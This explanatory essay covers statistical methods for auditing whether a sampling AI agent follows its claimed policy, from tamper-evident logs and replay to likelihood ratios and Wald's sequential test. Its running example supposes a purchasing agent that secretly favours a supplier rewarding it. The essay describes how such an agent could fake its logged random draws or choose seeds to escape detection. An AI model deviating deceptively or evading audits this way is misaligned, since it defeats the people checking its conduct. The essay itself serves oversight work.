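# Evidentiary thresholds for accusing a stochastic AI agent of deviating from its claimed policy

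## How accountable systems expose faulty nodes, and why random choice defeats them

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that acts in other systems on someone's behalf, for example by querying databases, sending messages, placing orders or paying bills. The people and firms that deal with it can rarely see inside it. They have a description of how it should act, supplied by the agent or its operator, and at best a record of what it did. Eventually, someone will allege that the record doesn't match the description. Computer scientists have worked out how to support such an allegation against machines that behave the same way every time. But most AI agents choose their actions partly at random, so they can do something very unlikely without breaking any rule.

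The established method comes from research on distributed systems, which are groups of computers (nodes) that exchange messages and often have different owners. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes how nodes can check one another and prove misbehaviour to third parties. Its guarantees are very strong, but they hold only if correct nodes are deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs.

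### Policies, sampled actions and logs

In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns a probability to every available action in every situation. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action, while a stochastic policy spreads it over several. An agent with a stochastic policy draws one action at random according to these probabilities, and the action it draws is called a sampled action.

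Language models work this way for each token (a word or piece of a word). *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sampling as turning the model's output into a probability distribution and then picking a token from it by chance. A setting called temperature controls how widely the draws spread, and at temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token. Agents in ordinary use seldom run at 0. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, uses a temperature of 1.0 because that is most providers' default. Its simulated tools always return the same output for the same input, so any difference between two runs comes from the model.

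Suppose a purchasing agent chooses a supplier for each order a company places. Its claimed policy is to send each order to supplier C with probability 0.01, independently of earlier orders. An auditor suspects that the agent deviates from this policy and that the real probability is 0.03, because C rewards the agent for the business. Any single order is consistent with both policies, but over a thousand orders the claimed policy would send an average of ten to C and the suspected policy an average of thirty.

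The example assumes that the log is authentic and that the claim is a definite probability distribution, with a probability of 0.01 rather than "rarely" or "only when the price is right".

A log here is a record of the agent's inputs and actions that nobody can alter unnoticed. *PeerReview* describes a standard way to build one. Each entry includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry and the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. With each message, the node sends a signed copy of its latest hash. If it later cannot produce a matching log, the recipient has proof of tampering. To catch a node that keeps two logs and shows a different one to each partner, other nodes pool the signed hashes they have received and demand a single chain that contains them all.

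The need for such records is widely accepted for AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes auditability among its principles for agents, and advises developers to log inputs, tool calls, parameters and outcomes, and deployers to make the logs tamper-evident. Practice lags behind this guidance. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found only two approaches in their survey with any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records, although in their own tests, checking actions before execution and keeping such records added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds. They also distinguish between an action that appears in the log and one that an auditor can reconstruct. An entry showing that the agent called a database is of little use without the query or the returned data.

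Even when the cryptography is sound, the log's authenticity has to be assumed. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, a system for sealing records of agent runs, concedes that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record and that no later check will detect it. In the purchasing example nobody has done this, and the log correctly records every order and where it went.

### Replay on a reference implementation

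PeerReview assigns every node a set of witnesses, other nodes that audit it from time to time. A witness requests all log entries since the last audit and checks that the hash chain is intact. It then starts its own copy of the reference implementation, the software the node should be running, from a saved snapshot of the node's state. It feeds this copy the logged inputs and compares its outputs with the logged ones. Since the software is deterministic, any discrepancy means that the node is faulty. The witness needs no written specification of correct behaviour, because the software itself serves as one.

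Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel illustrate this with a toy protocol in which each node has ten units of storage to lend. A server must grant a request if it has enough units free, and must otherwise hold the request until some come back. Suppose a server grants eight units and then, with nothing returned, grants five more. When a witness replays the log, the reference copy holds the second request, but the log contains a grant. The witness now has a signed piece of log that the correct software could not have produced, and anyone else can repeat the replay. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, an earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, calls such evidence a "signed confession".

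They state what a perfect detector would achieve as two requirements:

- Ideal completeness: whenever a node becomes faulty, all correct nodes expose it.
- Ideal accuracy: no correct node ever exposes a correct node.

Accuracy here means that no innocent node is ever accused, unlike a classifier's accuracy, which is its share of right answers. A detector that accuses nobody is therefore perfectly accurate. The working system keeps this guarantee in full and relaxes only completeness, partly because some faults never affect a message that a correct node sees.

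In PeerReview, a node is exposed when other nodes hold proof that it misbehaved. Suspicion is a weaker status for cases where proof is missing. If a node fails to acknowledge a message, the other nodes cannot tell whether it is ignoring the message on purpose or the network is slow, so they suspect it until the acknowledgement arrives. Exposure is permanent because the evidence can still be checked after the node has discarded the old log entries. For AI agents, an accusation corresponds to exposure because it is a public verdict of deviation backed by evidence that others can check, while a suspicion is a provisional flag that can be withdrawn.

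With deterministic software, a single bad output is enough to expose a faulty node. In one experiment, three faulty nodes in a peer-to-peer email system tried to censor a stored object by replying that it did not exist, and witnesses exposed them after their first incorrect response. Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, in *Accountable Virtual Machines*, extended the approach to unmodified software by recording the execution of a whole virtual machine. In tests, their system could detect all 26 cheats they had downloaded from the Internet for the online game Counterstrike, without prior knowledge of how any of them worked.

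### Why a mismatch proves nothing about a sampling agent

When a witness replays the purchasing agent's log, the reference copy receives the same orders in the same sequence but draws its own suppliers. On any one order, an honest agent and an honest copy disagree about whether to use C with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.02. Over a hundred orders, the chance of at least one disagreement is about 86 percent. For an agent that actually uses C with probability 0.03, the chance is about 98 percent. A witness who treated every discrepancy as a fault would expose most honest agents within a hundred orders and learn almost nothing about the dishonest ones. *CSAR* (Backes, Druschel and colleagues, 2009) describes this problem in PeerReview, where a random difference between a node's choice and its reference implementation's "would be classified incorrectly as a fault".

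The test could be loosened to match *Accountable Virtual Machines*, which counts a machine as correct if the reference machine *can* produce the same output from the same starting state and inputs. Read literally, this definition clears the purchasing agent whatever it does, because the claimed policy can produce any sequence of suppliers, even a hundred orders to C in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 10^200. Replay therefore loses accuracy under the strict test and completeness under the loose one. It allows no test in between because it only checks whether two outputs agree.

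Replay and rule-checking still work wherever the claimed policy gives an action probability zero. If the agent claims never to pay a supplier outside an approved list, one logged payment to an outside supplier proves that it deviated. Nian and colleagues concentrate on rules of this type, such as a rule that a certain tool requires the user's prior approval. Checking such a rule against the log returns "comply", "violate" or, when the log lacks a field that the rule depends on, "undecidable". The claim about supplier C can't be checked this way, because no single order complies with or violates a probability of 0.01, even when the log is complete.

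The obvious remedy is to remove the randomness. PeerReview does this for ordinary programs by saving the seed, the starting number from which a pseudo-random generator computes its whole sequence, so that the replay makes the same "random" choices. This is surprisingly hard with language models. Thinking Machines asked one large model for 1,000 completions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0, where chance should play no part, and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The texts differed because the server processes requests in batches of varying size, and batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Since each addition involves rounding, a different order can change the result slightly, which can be enough to change the choice between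 two close candidates. After the researchers rewrote the relevant routines to remove the effect of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the improved deterministic version took 42 seconds for a job that the standard software finished in 26.

This affects some whole tasks more than others. In *ContractBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents run at temperature 0, 86.6 percent of model-task pairs gave the same result in all three runs, and most of the variation came from a few timing-sensitive tasks. That reproducibility is decent for a benchmark but far too low for a witness who exposes a node at the first discrepancy.

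Suppose engineers make the purchasing agent exactly reproducible from its seed. Backes and colleagues point out that anyone given the seed can also predict future choices. Supplier C could work out which orders it would receive and raise its price on only those. Letting the agent pick a new seed after each audit is no better, since a dishonest agent would pick seeds that favour C. Cryptographic methods such as CSAR make random draws verifiable afterwards without making them predictable, but they help only with agents whose designers have built them in.

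Logging each random draw and replaying from the log is not enough either. *Accountable Virtual Machines* relies on recording nondeterministic events, which works well for a timer interrupt, but the purchasing agent's draw is itself in dispute. An agent that favours C could log "the draw came out as C" whenever it chose C, and the replay would match perfectly. Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with external inputs, where a faulty weather station reports a light breeze as a heavy gale and nothing in its own log reveals the error. NovaFabric's "mocked" replay has the same limit. It plays back the model's stored responses, so it can reconstruct what happened in a run but cannot test whether the model drew those responses with the claimed probabilities.

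Auditors can also define a match in different ways. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) describes agents that reach the same decision about a transaction through different sequences of tool calls, sometimes only because two independent lookups ran in a different order. Such runs match if the auditor compares decisions, but not if the auditor compares call sequences. In the purchasing example, the action is only the choice of supplier, which removes this ambiguity, but the choice is still random.

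### False accusations and misses

The auditor can only look at many orders together and check whether C turns up too often. Any rule for deciding this can lead to two kinds of error. The false-accusation rate, alpha, is the probability of accusing an agent that follows its claimed policy, which can happen after an unlucky run. The miss rate, beta, is the probability of failing to accuse a deviating agent within the period considered.

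Designers of intrusion detection systems, which look for attacks on computer networks, have long had to trade these errors against each other when they relied on heuristics. Haeberlen and colleagues count it among PeerReview's advantages that it avoids the trade. Random choice brings it back. Suppose the auditor examines exactly one hundred orders and accuses the agent if the number sent to C reaches some limit:

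| Accuse if C receives at least | False-accusation rate (true probability 0.01) | Miss rate (true probability 0.03) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 orders | 26% | 19% |
| 3 orders | 8% | 42% |
| 4 orders | 2% | 65% |

None of these rules works well. The limit that keeps false accusations down to 2 percent misses about two in three deviating agents, and a limit low enough to catch four in five would falsely accuse a quarter of the honest ones. With a thousand orders and a limit of twenty, the false-accusation rate falls to about 0.3 percent and the miss rate to about 2 percent. Both rates stay above zero however long the log grows, because an honest agent can always exceed the limit by chance and a deviating agent can always stay within it by chance.

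## What one improbable action shows

A few actions in a log can each prove a deviation on their own, like the payment to a supplier outside the approved list, which had probability zero under the claimed policy. If the policy had given such payments a probability of one in a million, this payment would have been compatible with it.

*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015), which studies agents that have to guess how other agents behave, gives an example. An agent chooses among three actions at each of five steps, and an observer has a hypothesis about the probability of each action. Under that hypothesis, the five actions the agent takes have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The chance of all five together is about 1 in 2,000, but the observer cannot reject the hypothesis outright because every action had a positive probability.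 If the agent had instead chosen the first of the three actions at the fourth step, which had probability zero under the hypothesis, the observer could have rejected it immediately.

Probabilities of exactly zero are less common than they look, because a language model normally gives every token some positive probability. A true zero usually comes from something added around the model, such as a filter that removes unlikely tokens before one is drawn or a program that blocks certain tool calls. If an operator writes "never" when the truth is "one time in a million", the agent will eventually violate the claim. An auditor who then reports a deviation is right, since the actual policy differs from the claimed one.

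### The failure of modus tollens

When the probability is zero, the auditor's argument has a form that logicians call modus tollens: if X then Y; not Y; therefore not X. It is tempting to use the same form when the probability is merely small:

1. If the agent follows its claimed policy, it is very unlikely to take this action.
2. The agent took this action.
3. Therefore the agent probably does not follow its claimed policy.

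Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. The philosopher Elliott Sober gives the example of drawing the seven of hearts from a deck of cards in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* (2002). A normal deck gives that card a probability of only 1 in 52, but nobody would conclude from the draw that the deck is probably abnormal. Modus tollens therefore doesn't work when probability replaces certainty, although Sober grants that some other arguments do. For example, if X makes Y very probable, and X turns out to be true and is all we have learned, then Y is very probable.

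Even a probability far smaller than 1 in 52 is not enough by itself to reject a claimed policy. The biologist Richard Dawkins, whom Sober quotes, proposed rejecting any theory of the origin of life that gives life on Earth a probability below 1 in 100 billion billion. Sober replies that a good theory gives even smaller probabilities to long sequences of events. A roulette wheel has a 1 in 38 chance of landing on double-zero, so in 3,800 spins we expect 100 double-zeros. If we get exactly 100, the probability of that particular sequence of results is about 1.5 in 10^201, which is less than the 1 in 10^200 that the claimed policy gives to a hundred orders in a row to supplier C. The roulette sequence gives no reason to doubt the wheel, while the run of orders would persuade almost anyone that the agent had deviated, so the difference must lie in something other than how small the probability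 is.

An action that is improbable under the claimed policy need not count even slightly against that policy. Sober illustrates this with an example from the statistician Richard Royall. A valet fetches one of two urns. In the first, 2 percent of the balls are white, and in the second, 0.0001 percent are. You draw a ball and it is white. This draw is improbable from the first urn but 20,000 times less probable from the second, so it is strong evidence that the valet brought the first. An argument that uses an improbable observation as evidence against a hypothesis therefore also needs a premise about how probable the observation would be if the hypothesis were false.

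### Every long output is improbable

Language models produce improbable sequences all the time. The surprise of an event, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so an event with a probability of about 0.37 has a surprise of 1 nat. Because probabilities multiply along a sequence, surprises add. If a model's answers average 1 nat per token, a typical 100-token answer has a surprise of 100 nats, or a probability of e^-100, about 4 in 10^44. Any fixed limit on how improbable an output may be would therefore lead to accusations against honest agents simply for writing at length.

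An auditor can compare an action's surprise with the surprise the policy normally produces. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves that the average surprise per token of a long text from a language model is almost always close to the average entropy of the distributions from which the model drew the tokens. A distribution's entropy is the expected surprise of a draw from it. Long outputs that meet this condition form the model's "typical set", and a text can fall outside it by being too improbable or too probable.

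The purchasing agent shows how a log can be too probable. Counting only whether each order goes to C, an order to C has a surprisal of 4.6 nats under the claimed policy, and any other order has 0.01. A particular log of a thousand orders with the expected ten to C has a total surprisal of 56 nats, or a probability of about 5 in 10^25. The most probable log has no orders to C and a probability of about 4 in 100,000, but an auditor who saw it would rightly wonder whether the agent was avoiding C.

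The same comparison works for one action. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) tests an agent's whole history using scores, one of which divides the probability of the chosen action by that of the most probable action available. If an agent chooses evenly among a hundred suppliers, every choice has a probability of 0.01 and scores 1, the maximum. If it gives its favourite supplier 90 percent of orders and supplier C 1 percent, an order to C scores about 0.01. A low score on a single order shows only that the action was unusual, because an honest agent following this policy also sends one order in a hundred to C.

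### Fisher's disjunction

R. A. Fisher, the statistician who did most to establish significance testing, thought that a result counts against a theory that makes it very improbable. In such a case, he wrote, either a rare chance has occurred or the theory is not true. Sober agrees that one of the two must hold but denies that this gives us evidence against the theory.

Fisher's position is stronger than the seven of hearts example suggests. A significance test uses a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one on some chosen measure, such as the number of double-zeros, rather than the probability of the exact result. On that measure, 100 in 3,800 spins is ordinary, so the test gives no reason to doubt the wheel. Sober objects that this ignores the exact sequence, which is part of the evidence. But if the only question is whether the wheel has a different fixed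 probability of double-zero, the order of the results adds no information to the count. Widaman (2023), in *A Note on Statistical Hypothesis Testing*, also rejects the view that modus tollens loses its force once it becomes probabilistic.

Fisher's method works poorly for a single order, though. Under the claimed policy, the p-value of one order to C is 0.01. Many fields would call this significant, but an auditor who accused agents on that basis would accuse about 63 percent of honest ones within a hundred orders. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, who defends significance tests, distinguishes an isolated significant result from strong evidence for this reason in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2018). Her criterion is whether one could regularly produce such results if the theory were true. According to the encyclopedia entry *Fisher, R. A. (1890–1962)*, Fisher himself recommended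 likelihood for comparing hypotheses, and significance tests when the probability of the observation under the alternative can't be computed. The auditor of the purchasing agent can compute it, because the alternative is that C receives orders with probability 0.03.

### The likelihood ratio of a single action

The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed the law of likelihood in 1965, and Anthony Edwards and Royall later built theories of evidence on it. Under this law, an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly. For an accusation, the ratio is the probability of the action under a stated deviation divided by its probability under the claimed policy. For one order to C, the ratio is 0.03 / 0.01 = 3.

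The ratio changes with the stated deviation, even though the order is the same:

| Stated deviation: probability of C | Ratio for an order to C | Ratio for an order elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 1.005 |
| 0.03 | 3 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

If we suspect the agent of avoiding C, as in the first row, an order to C is evidence in the agent's favour, just as in the example of the two urns.

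A ratio of 3 is weak evidence. If honest and deviating agents were equally common, one in four of the agents whose next order went to C would be honest, and the share would be higher if deviation were rarer. The p-value of 0.01 doesn't show this. In *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of P values*, Colquhoun similarly notes that in ordinary experiments a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to odds of only about 3 to 1 in favour of a real effect, although readers may wrongly infer 19 to 1. For coin tossing, *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values for testing success probabilities* (2024) puts the highest possible likelihood ratio at 6.8 for a p-value of 0.05.

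Likelihood ratios can also mislead an auditor who specifies the wrong deviation. Mayo discusses an example of Royall's in which a new treatment succeeds in 9 of 17 patients, while the old one succeeds in 20 percent. A significance test of the hypothesis that the new treatment's success rate is also 20 percent gives a p-value of about 0.003. The likelihood ratio for a success rate of 80 percent over 20 percent is only 4, which Royall calls weak evidence, but for 50 percent over 20 percent it is about 89. The significance test correctly indicated that 20 percent was too low, and the first ratio was small because 80 percent was a poor guess at the new treatment's success rate.

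Hacking himself later abandoned the law. In a passage that Mayo quotes, he imagines capturing an enemy tank with the serial number 2176, from a series that starts at 1. The best-supported guess is that the enemy made exactly 2,176 tanks, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 over a guess of 3,000. Hacking doubted that this ratio expresses the same amount of support as an equal ratio between two measurements of a width. To address this problem, Mayo follows Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson in asking how often the procedure would produce such a large ratio if the hypothesis under test were true.

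If the auditor states the deviation beforehand, an honest agent produces a ratio above r with probability less than 1/r. This is because the claimed policy gives each action with such a ratio less than 1/r of the probability that the deviation gives it, and the deviation's probabilities for these actions add up to at most 1. An honest agent therefore has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a ratio above 1,000, whatever the subject matter.

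### When a single action weighs heavily

No deviation can give an action a probability above 1, so the ratio for a single action cannot exceed 1 divided by its claimed probability. For an order to C, the maximum is 100, which applies only if the deviation is always choosing C. An action with a claimed probability of zero has no maximum ratio, which is why it refutes the policy. A single action with a tiny but nonzero claimed probability can be very strong evidence if a stated deviation makes it likely.

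Suppose the purchasing agent puts an eight-digit reference number on each order and claims to draw it at random, so each number has a probability of 1 in 100 million. An informant tells the auditor that the agent will signal to supplier C by putting 20461188 on its next order. The auditor writes this down as a deviation that gives the number a probability of 0.9. If the next order does carry 20461188, the likelihood ratio is 90 million in favor of the deviation. Under the claimed policy, that number was as improbable as any other, and it is evidence of deviation because it was predicted in advance.

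Exam cheating can work the same way. *The Concept of Statistical Significance in Testing Hypotheses*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, describes two students who sat next to each other at a college-entrance exam in Kentucky in 1987 and gave identical answers to 211 of 219 questions, including many wrong ones. Any particular pair of answer sheets is extremely improbable, but copying, a familiar deviation, makes close agreement likely. The shared wrong answers matter most, because two good students would agree on the right ones anyway.

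### Hypotheses framed after the fact

Now suppose there was no informant and the next order carries the number 58203377. Someone points out that this number had a probability of 1 in 100 million and proposes that the agent meant to use exactly this number. Under that hypothesis the observed number has a probability of 1, so the ratio is 100 million, higher than in the informant's case. But the same reasoning works for any number, so it produces the same ratio against an honest agent on every order.

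Mayo quotes the statistician George Barnard's observation that there is always the rival hypothesis that "things just had to turn out the way they actually did". Royall accepted that this applies to his own theory. If you shuffle a deck and turn over the ace of diamonds, that result is 52 times as probable if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds as it is if the deck is normal. Whatever card you turn over, the same comparison favours a trick deck made up entirely of that card. Royall argued that the card really is strong evidence for the trick deck over the normal one, and that we remain unconvinced because we thought trick decks very unlikely to begin with.

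*Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (Mayo, 2014) objects that this leaves the hard part to the accuser's judgment, and the accuser may find the new hypothesis entirely plausible. Mayo compares the method to a Texan who fires at the side of a barn and then paints a target around the holes. Michael Lew, a reader of the post, replied that the law compares only hypotheses within the same statistical model, and that "it had to happen" belongs to a different one. Another reader asked what would stop someone from widening the model to include that hypothesis, and nothing would unless a rule were fixed in advance.

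The trick deck's advantage is illusory even by Royall's measure. Before the card is turned over, someone who suspects a deck of 52 identical cards has no reason to expect aces of diamonds rather than any other card. If the suspicion is spread evenly over all 52 possible trick decks, the ace of diamonds has a probability of 1 in 52, the same as with a normal deck, so the ratio is 1. Likewise, if the suspicion is only that the agent has *some* number in mind, 58203377 has a probability of 1 in 100 million. The apparent evidence came entirely from choosing the number after seeing it. Sober makes a related demand of the intelligent-design movement, the main target of his paper. The hypothesis that a designer made the eye and intended it to have exactly the features it has builds the observation into the explanation. To test it, one needs independent information about what the designer would want.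 For the purchasing agent, such information might be a rebate agreement with C.

An auditor who notices something odd in a log can still use it to form a hypothesis about a suspected deviation. The auditor then writes down the hypothesis and tests it only on orders that nobody has examined yet. To prove that the hypothesis came before the test, the auditor can publish a hash of it before opening the new part of the log.

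## Adding up evidence with the sequential probability ratio test

An order to supplier C has a likelihood ratio of 3, which is weak evidence that the purchasing agent deviates. An order to any other supplier has a ratio of 0.98, which is even weaker evidence that it doesn't. A log contains hundreds of orders, and the agent draws the supplier for each one independently. The probability of the log under either policy is therefore the product of the probabilities of its orders, and the log's likelihood ratio is the product of their ratios. For example, two orders to C and one to another supplier give a ratio of 3 × 3 × 0.98, or about 8.8, in favour of the deviation.

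Long products are awkward to handle, so statisticians usually take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log ratio = 1.099 × (orders to C) − 0.0204 × (other orders)

A total of zero means the log fits both policies equally well. One order to C raises the total by as much as 54 other orders lower it. An honest agent sends so few orders to C that its total falls by an average of 0.00922 per order. If an agent really uses C with probability 0.03, its total rises by an average of 0.01316 per order. This average gain is the KL divergence, a measure of how distinguishable two policies are. Both totals fluctuate a good deal, but over a long log they move apart.

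### Probabilities that depend on the situation

Few agents have a policy as simple as a fixed 1 percent. Suppose the agent claims to use C for 1 percent of ordinary orders and for 20 percent of the orders on which C quotes the lowest price, and the auditor suspects favouritism only on the ordinary ones. An order to C at the lowest price then has a probability of 0.2 under both the claimed and the suspected policy, so its ratio is 1 and it adds nothing to the total. A policy can also depend on earlier orders. Suppose the agent claims to halve C's chances on the next order after one that went to C, and the suspected policy ignores this rule. A second ordinary order to C in a row then has a ratio of 0.03 / 0.005 = 6.

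The addition works as before, as long as the auditor calculates each term from the probabilities that applied when the agent acted. Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025) give the general form in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, where each term is conditional on everything observed earlier. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) use it in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* to check whether an agent complies with a stated policy. For each action, they divide its probability under a suspected policy by its probability under the stated policy, both given the current state, and they multiply these ratios across all logged actions.

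The auditor doesn't need a model of the market to compute the ratio. The chance that a particular order arrives, or that C quotes a particular price, is the same whichever policy the agent follows, so it appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. But the log has to record the situation, including the quoted prices. Without them, the auditor cannot tell whether an order to C had a claimed probability of 0.01 or 0.2.

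Gauthier et al. also prove that, if the agent follows the stated policy, the expected ratio of the next action is 1, whatever has happened so far. In the simple example, 1 percent of orders have a ratio of 3 and 99 percent have a ratio of 0.97 / 0.99, so the expected ratio is 0.03 + 0.97 = 1. An honest agent's ratio can rise by chance, but it does not rise on average.

### The best test for a fixed number of orders

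Suppose the auditor decides in advance how many orders to examine before giving a verdict. The best test for this case follows from a lemma that Neyman and Pearson published in 1933. As the textbook *Sequential Statistics* presents it, the most powerful test between two fully specified hypotheses rejects the first when the likelihood ratio reaches a threshold that depends on the false-accusation rate the auditor accepts. "Most powerful" means that no other test with the same or a lower false-accusation rate has a lower miss rate.

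We can see why by considering how the auditor chooses which set of possible logs will lead to an accusation. Adding a log to this set raises the false-accusation rate by the log's probability under the claimed policy and lowers the miss rate by its probability under the deviation. With a fixed limit on the false-accusation rate, the auditor should start with the logs that most reduce the miss rate relative to how much they raise the false-accusation rate. These are the logs with the highest likelihood ratios.

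For the purchasing agent, the ratio rises with the number of orders to C, so the lemma's test is to accuse the agent when that number reaches a threshold. With a hundred orders and a threshold of three, no other test of the same log could lower the 42 percent miss rate without raising the 8 percent false-accusation rate. To reduce the false-accusation rate to 0.1 percent and the miss rate to 5 percent, the auditor needs about 1,000 orders and a threshold of 22.

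Waiting for all 1,000 orders is often wasteful. If the first seven orders all go to C, the ratio is already 3^7, or 2,187, but the auditor must still wait for another 993 orders before reaching a verdict. Nor can the auditor repeat an ordinary significance test after each order and stop at the first significant result. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that someone who keeps checking the p-value this way is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

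### Wald's procedure

Abraham Wald, a statistician who worked on this problem during the Second World War, found a test that allows the auditor to look after every order. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, called it the sequential probability ratio test. It works as follows:

1. Before opening the log, the auditor writes down the claimed policy, one stated deviation, the acceptable false-accusation rate (alpha) and the acceptable miss rate (beta).
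2. The auditor calculates an upper boundary, (1 − beta) / alpha, and a lower boundary, beta / (1 − alpha).
3. The ratio starts at 1. The auditor reads one order and multiplies the ratio by that order's ratio.
4. If the ratio has reached the upper boundary, the auditor accuses the agent. If it has fallen to the lower boundary, the auditor clears the agent. If it lies between them, the auditor reads the next order.

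With alpha at 0.001 and beta at 0.05, the boundaries are 950 and about 0.05, or 6.86 and −2.99 on the logarithmic scale. Seven orders to C in a row at the start are enough for an accusation, and 147 orders without a single one to C are enough to clear the agent. Most logs take longer. Here is one that ends in an accusation:

| Orders examined | Orders to C so far | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
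| 100 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 300 | 7 | 5.5 |
| 400 | 10 | 21 |
| 500 | 14 | 235 |
| 524 | 15 | 442 |
| 525 | 16 | 1,326 |

After 100 orders, the agent has used C exactly as often as it claims to, and the evidence slightly favours its claim. The next few hundred orders reverse this, and by order 524 the log is 442 times as probable under the deviation as under the claimed policy. Most people would consider that strong evidence, but the auditor has committed to a threshold of 950 and keeps reading. The next order goes to C, which triples the ratio to about 1,300, above the threshold. C has now received 16 of 525 orders, or about 3 percent, as the stated deviation predicts.

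Clearing an agent means only that the log fits a probability of 0.01 much better than 0.03. An agent that secretly avoids C, using it with probability 0.005, also deviates from its claimed policy, but this test would usually clear it after about 200 orders, sooner than it would clear an honest agent.

### How far the error rates hold

The lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, prove that the limit on how often a single action produces a misleading ratio also applies to whole logs. Every log that ends in an accusation is at least 950 times as probable under the deviation as under the claimed policy, so an honest agent is at most 1/950 as likely to be accused as a deviating one. The same reasoning at the lower boundary limits the miss rate to about 0.05.

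Wald's two formulas come from treating these limits as equalities and solving for the boundaries. The limits would be equalities if the ratio always stopped exactly on a boundary, but it usually jumps past the upper one, as it did when it went from 442 to 1,326. Statisticians call this overshoot, and it makes Wald's formulas approximations.

Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, set out what the formulas still guarantee. The real false-accusation rate is at most alpha / (1 − beta), the real miss rate is at most beta / (1 − alpha), and their sum is at most alpha + beta. At least one of the two rates therefore stays within its target, but it may not be the false-accusation rate. In the example, the possible excess is negligible, because the false-accusation rate is at most 0.001 / 0.95, or about 0.00105. If the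 auditor tolerated a miss rate of 50 percent, the guaranteed limit on false accusations would rise to 0.002, twice the stated rate.

Overshoot makes the purchasing test stricter than it needs to be. One order can at most triple the ratio, so every accusation comes at a ratio between 950 and 2,850, and the real false-accusation rate lies between about 0.0003 and 0.001. A firm limit is still worth having for a public accusation, and Fischer and Ramdas show that boundaries of 1 / alpha and beta, here 1,000 and 0.05, keep both error rates within their targets without any approximation. For a deviating agent, the higher boundary adds only about four orders to the average length of the test, and the ratio for the log in the table crosses it too.

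They also propose a way to recover some of the evidence wasted by overshoot. A ratio of 1,326 leads to the same verdict as a ratio of 1,000, so the excess can be cut off. This lowers the expected ratio of the next order under the claimed policy to less than 1, so the order's ratio can be raised until the expectation is 1 again. Suppose the ratio stands at 442 and the boundary is 1,000. After an order to another supplier, an ordinary update would reduce the ratio by about 2 percent, while the corrected update would reduce it by only about 1.3 percent. In simulations with normally distributed data, where the test stopped only to reject the null hypothesis, the method reduced the number of observations needed by between 3.4 and 11.8 percent.

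### How many orders the test takes

The average length of the test follows from Wald's identity, which is in the MIT notes. When the steps are independent and have the same distribution, the average final total equals the average number of steps times the average step size. A deviating agent's total ends near 6.86 in 95 percent of cases and near −2.99 in the other 5 percent, so it averages 6.36. Dividing that by the agent's average gain of 0.01316 per order gives about 484 orders. An honest agent's total almost always ends near −2.99, and dividing that by its average loss of 0.00922 per order gives about 324 orders.

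The fixed test needs about 1,000 orders whether the agent is deviating or honest. With the same target error rates, Wald's test takes on average about half as many for a deviating agent and a third as many for an honest one. These averages don't include overshoot, which can add at most about 80 orders to the figure for the deviating agent. The number of orders needed also varies a lot between logs. Some logs will still be undecided after 1,000 orders, which happens when C has received between 16 and 24 of them and the ratio has not crossed a boundary earlier.

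Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any other test whose two error rates are no higher needs at least as many observations on average as the sequential probability ratio test, whichever hypothesis is true. The MIT notes call this "unexpectedly strong", since one might have expected that another test could use fewer orders on honest agents by using more on deviating ones.

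The reason is easier to see if we count the effort of examining each order and the greater harm of a wrong verdict. Future orders are independent of past ones, so the current ratio is all we need from the log to decide whether to continue. When the ratio is very high or very low, another order is unlikely to change the verdict and isn't worth examining. Continuing is worthwhile only when the ratio is in between, so the best rule has two boundaries. The original proof of this was incomplete. *Notes on the Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Skibinsky, 1963) showed that one step required the best rule to be certain to stop eventually, and that the available argument for this relied on the result of that same step. The paper repaired the proof, and the theorem stands.

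The optimality result has fairly strict conditions. The auditor must be choosing between two completely specified policies, and the actions must be independent and identically distributed. Wald's test is also optimal only among tests that match its actual error rates, which are hard to calculate because of overshoot. An auditor who uses the approximate boundaries gets a test that is optimal for some pair of error rates, but probably not the pair they wanted.

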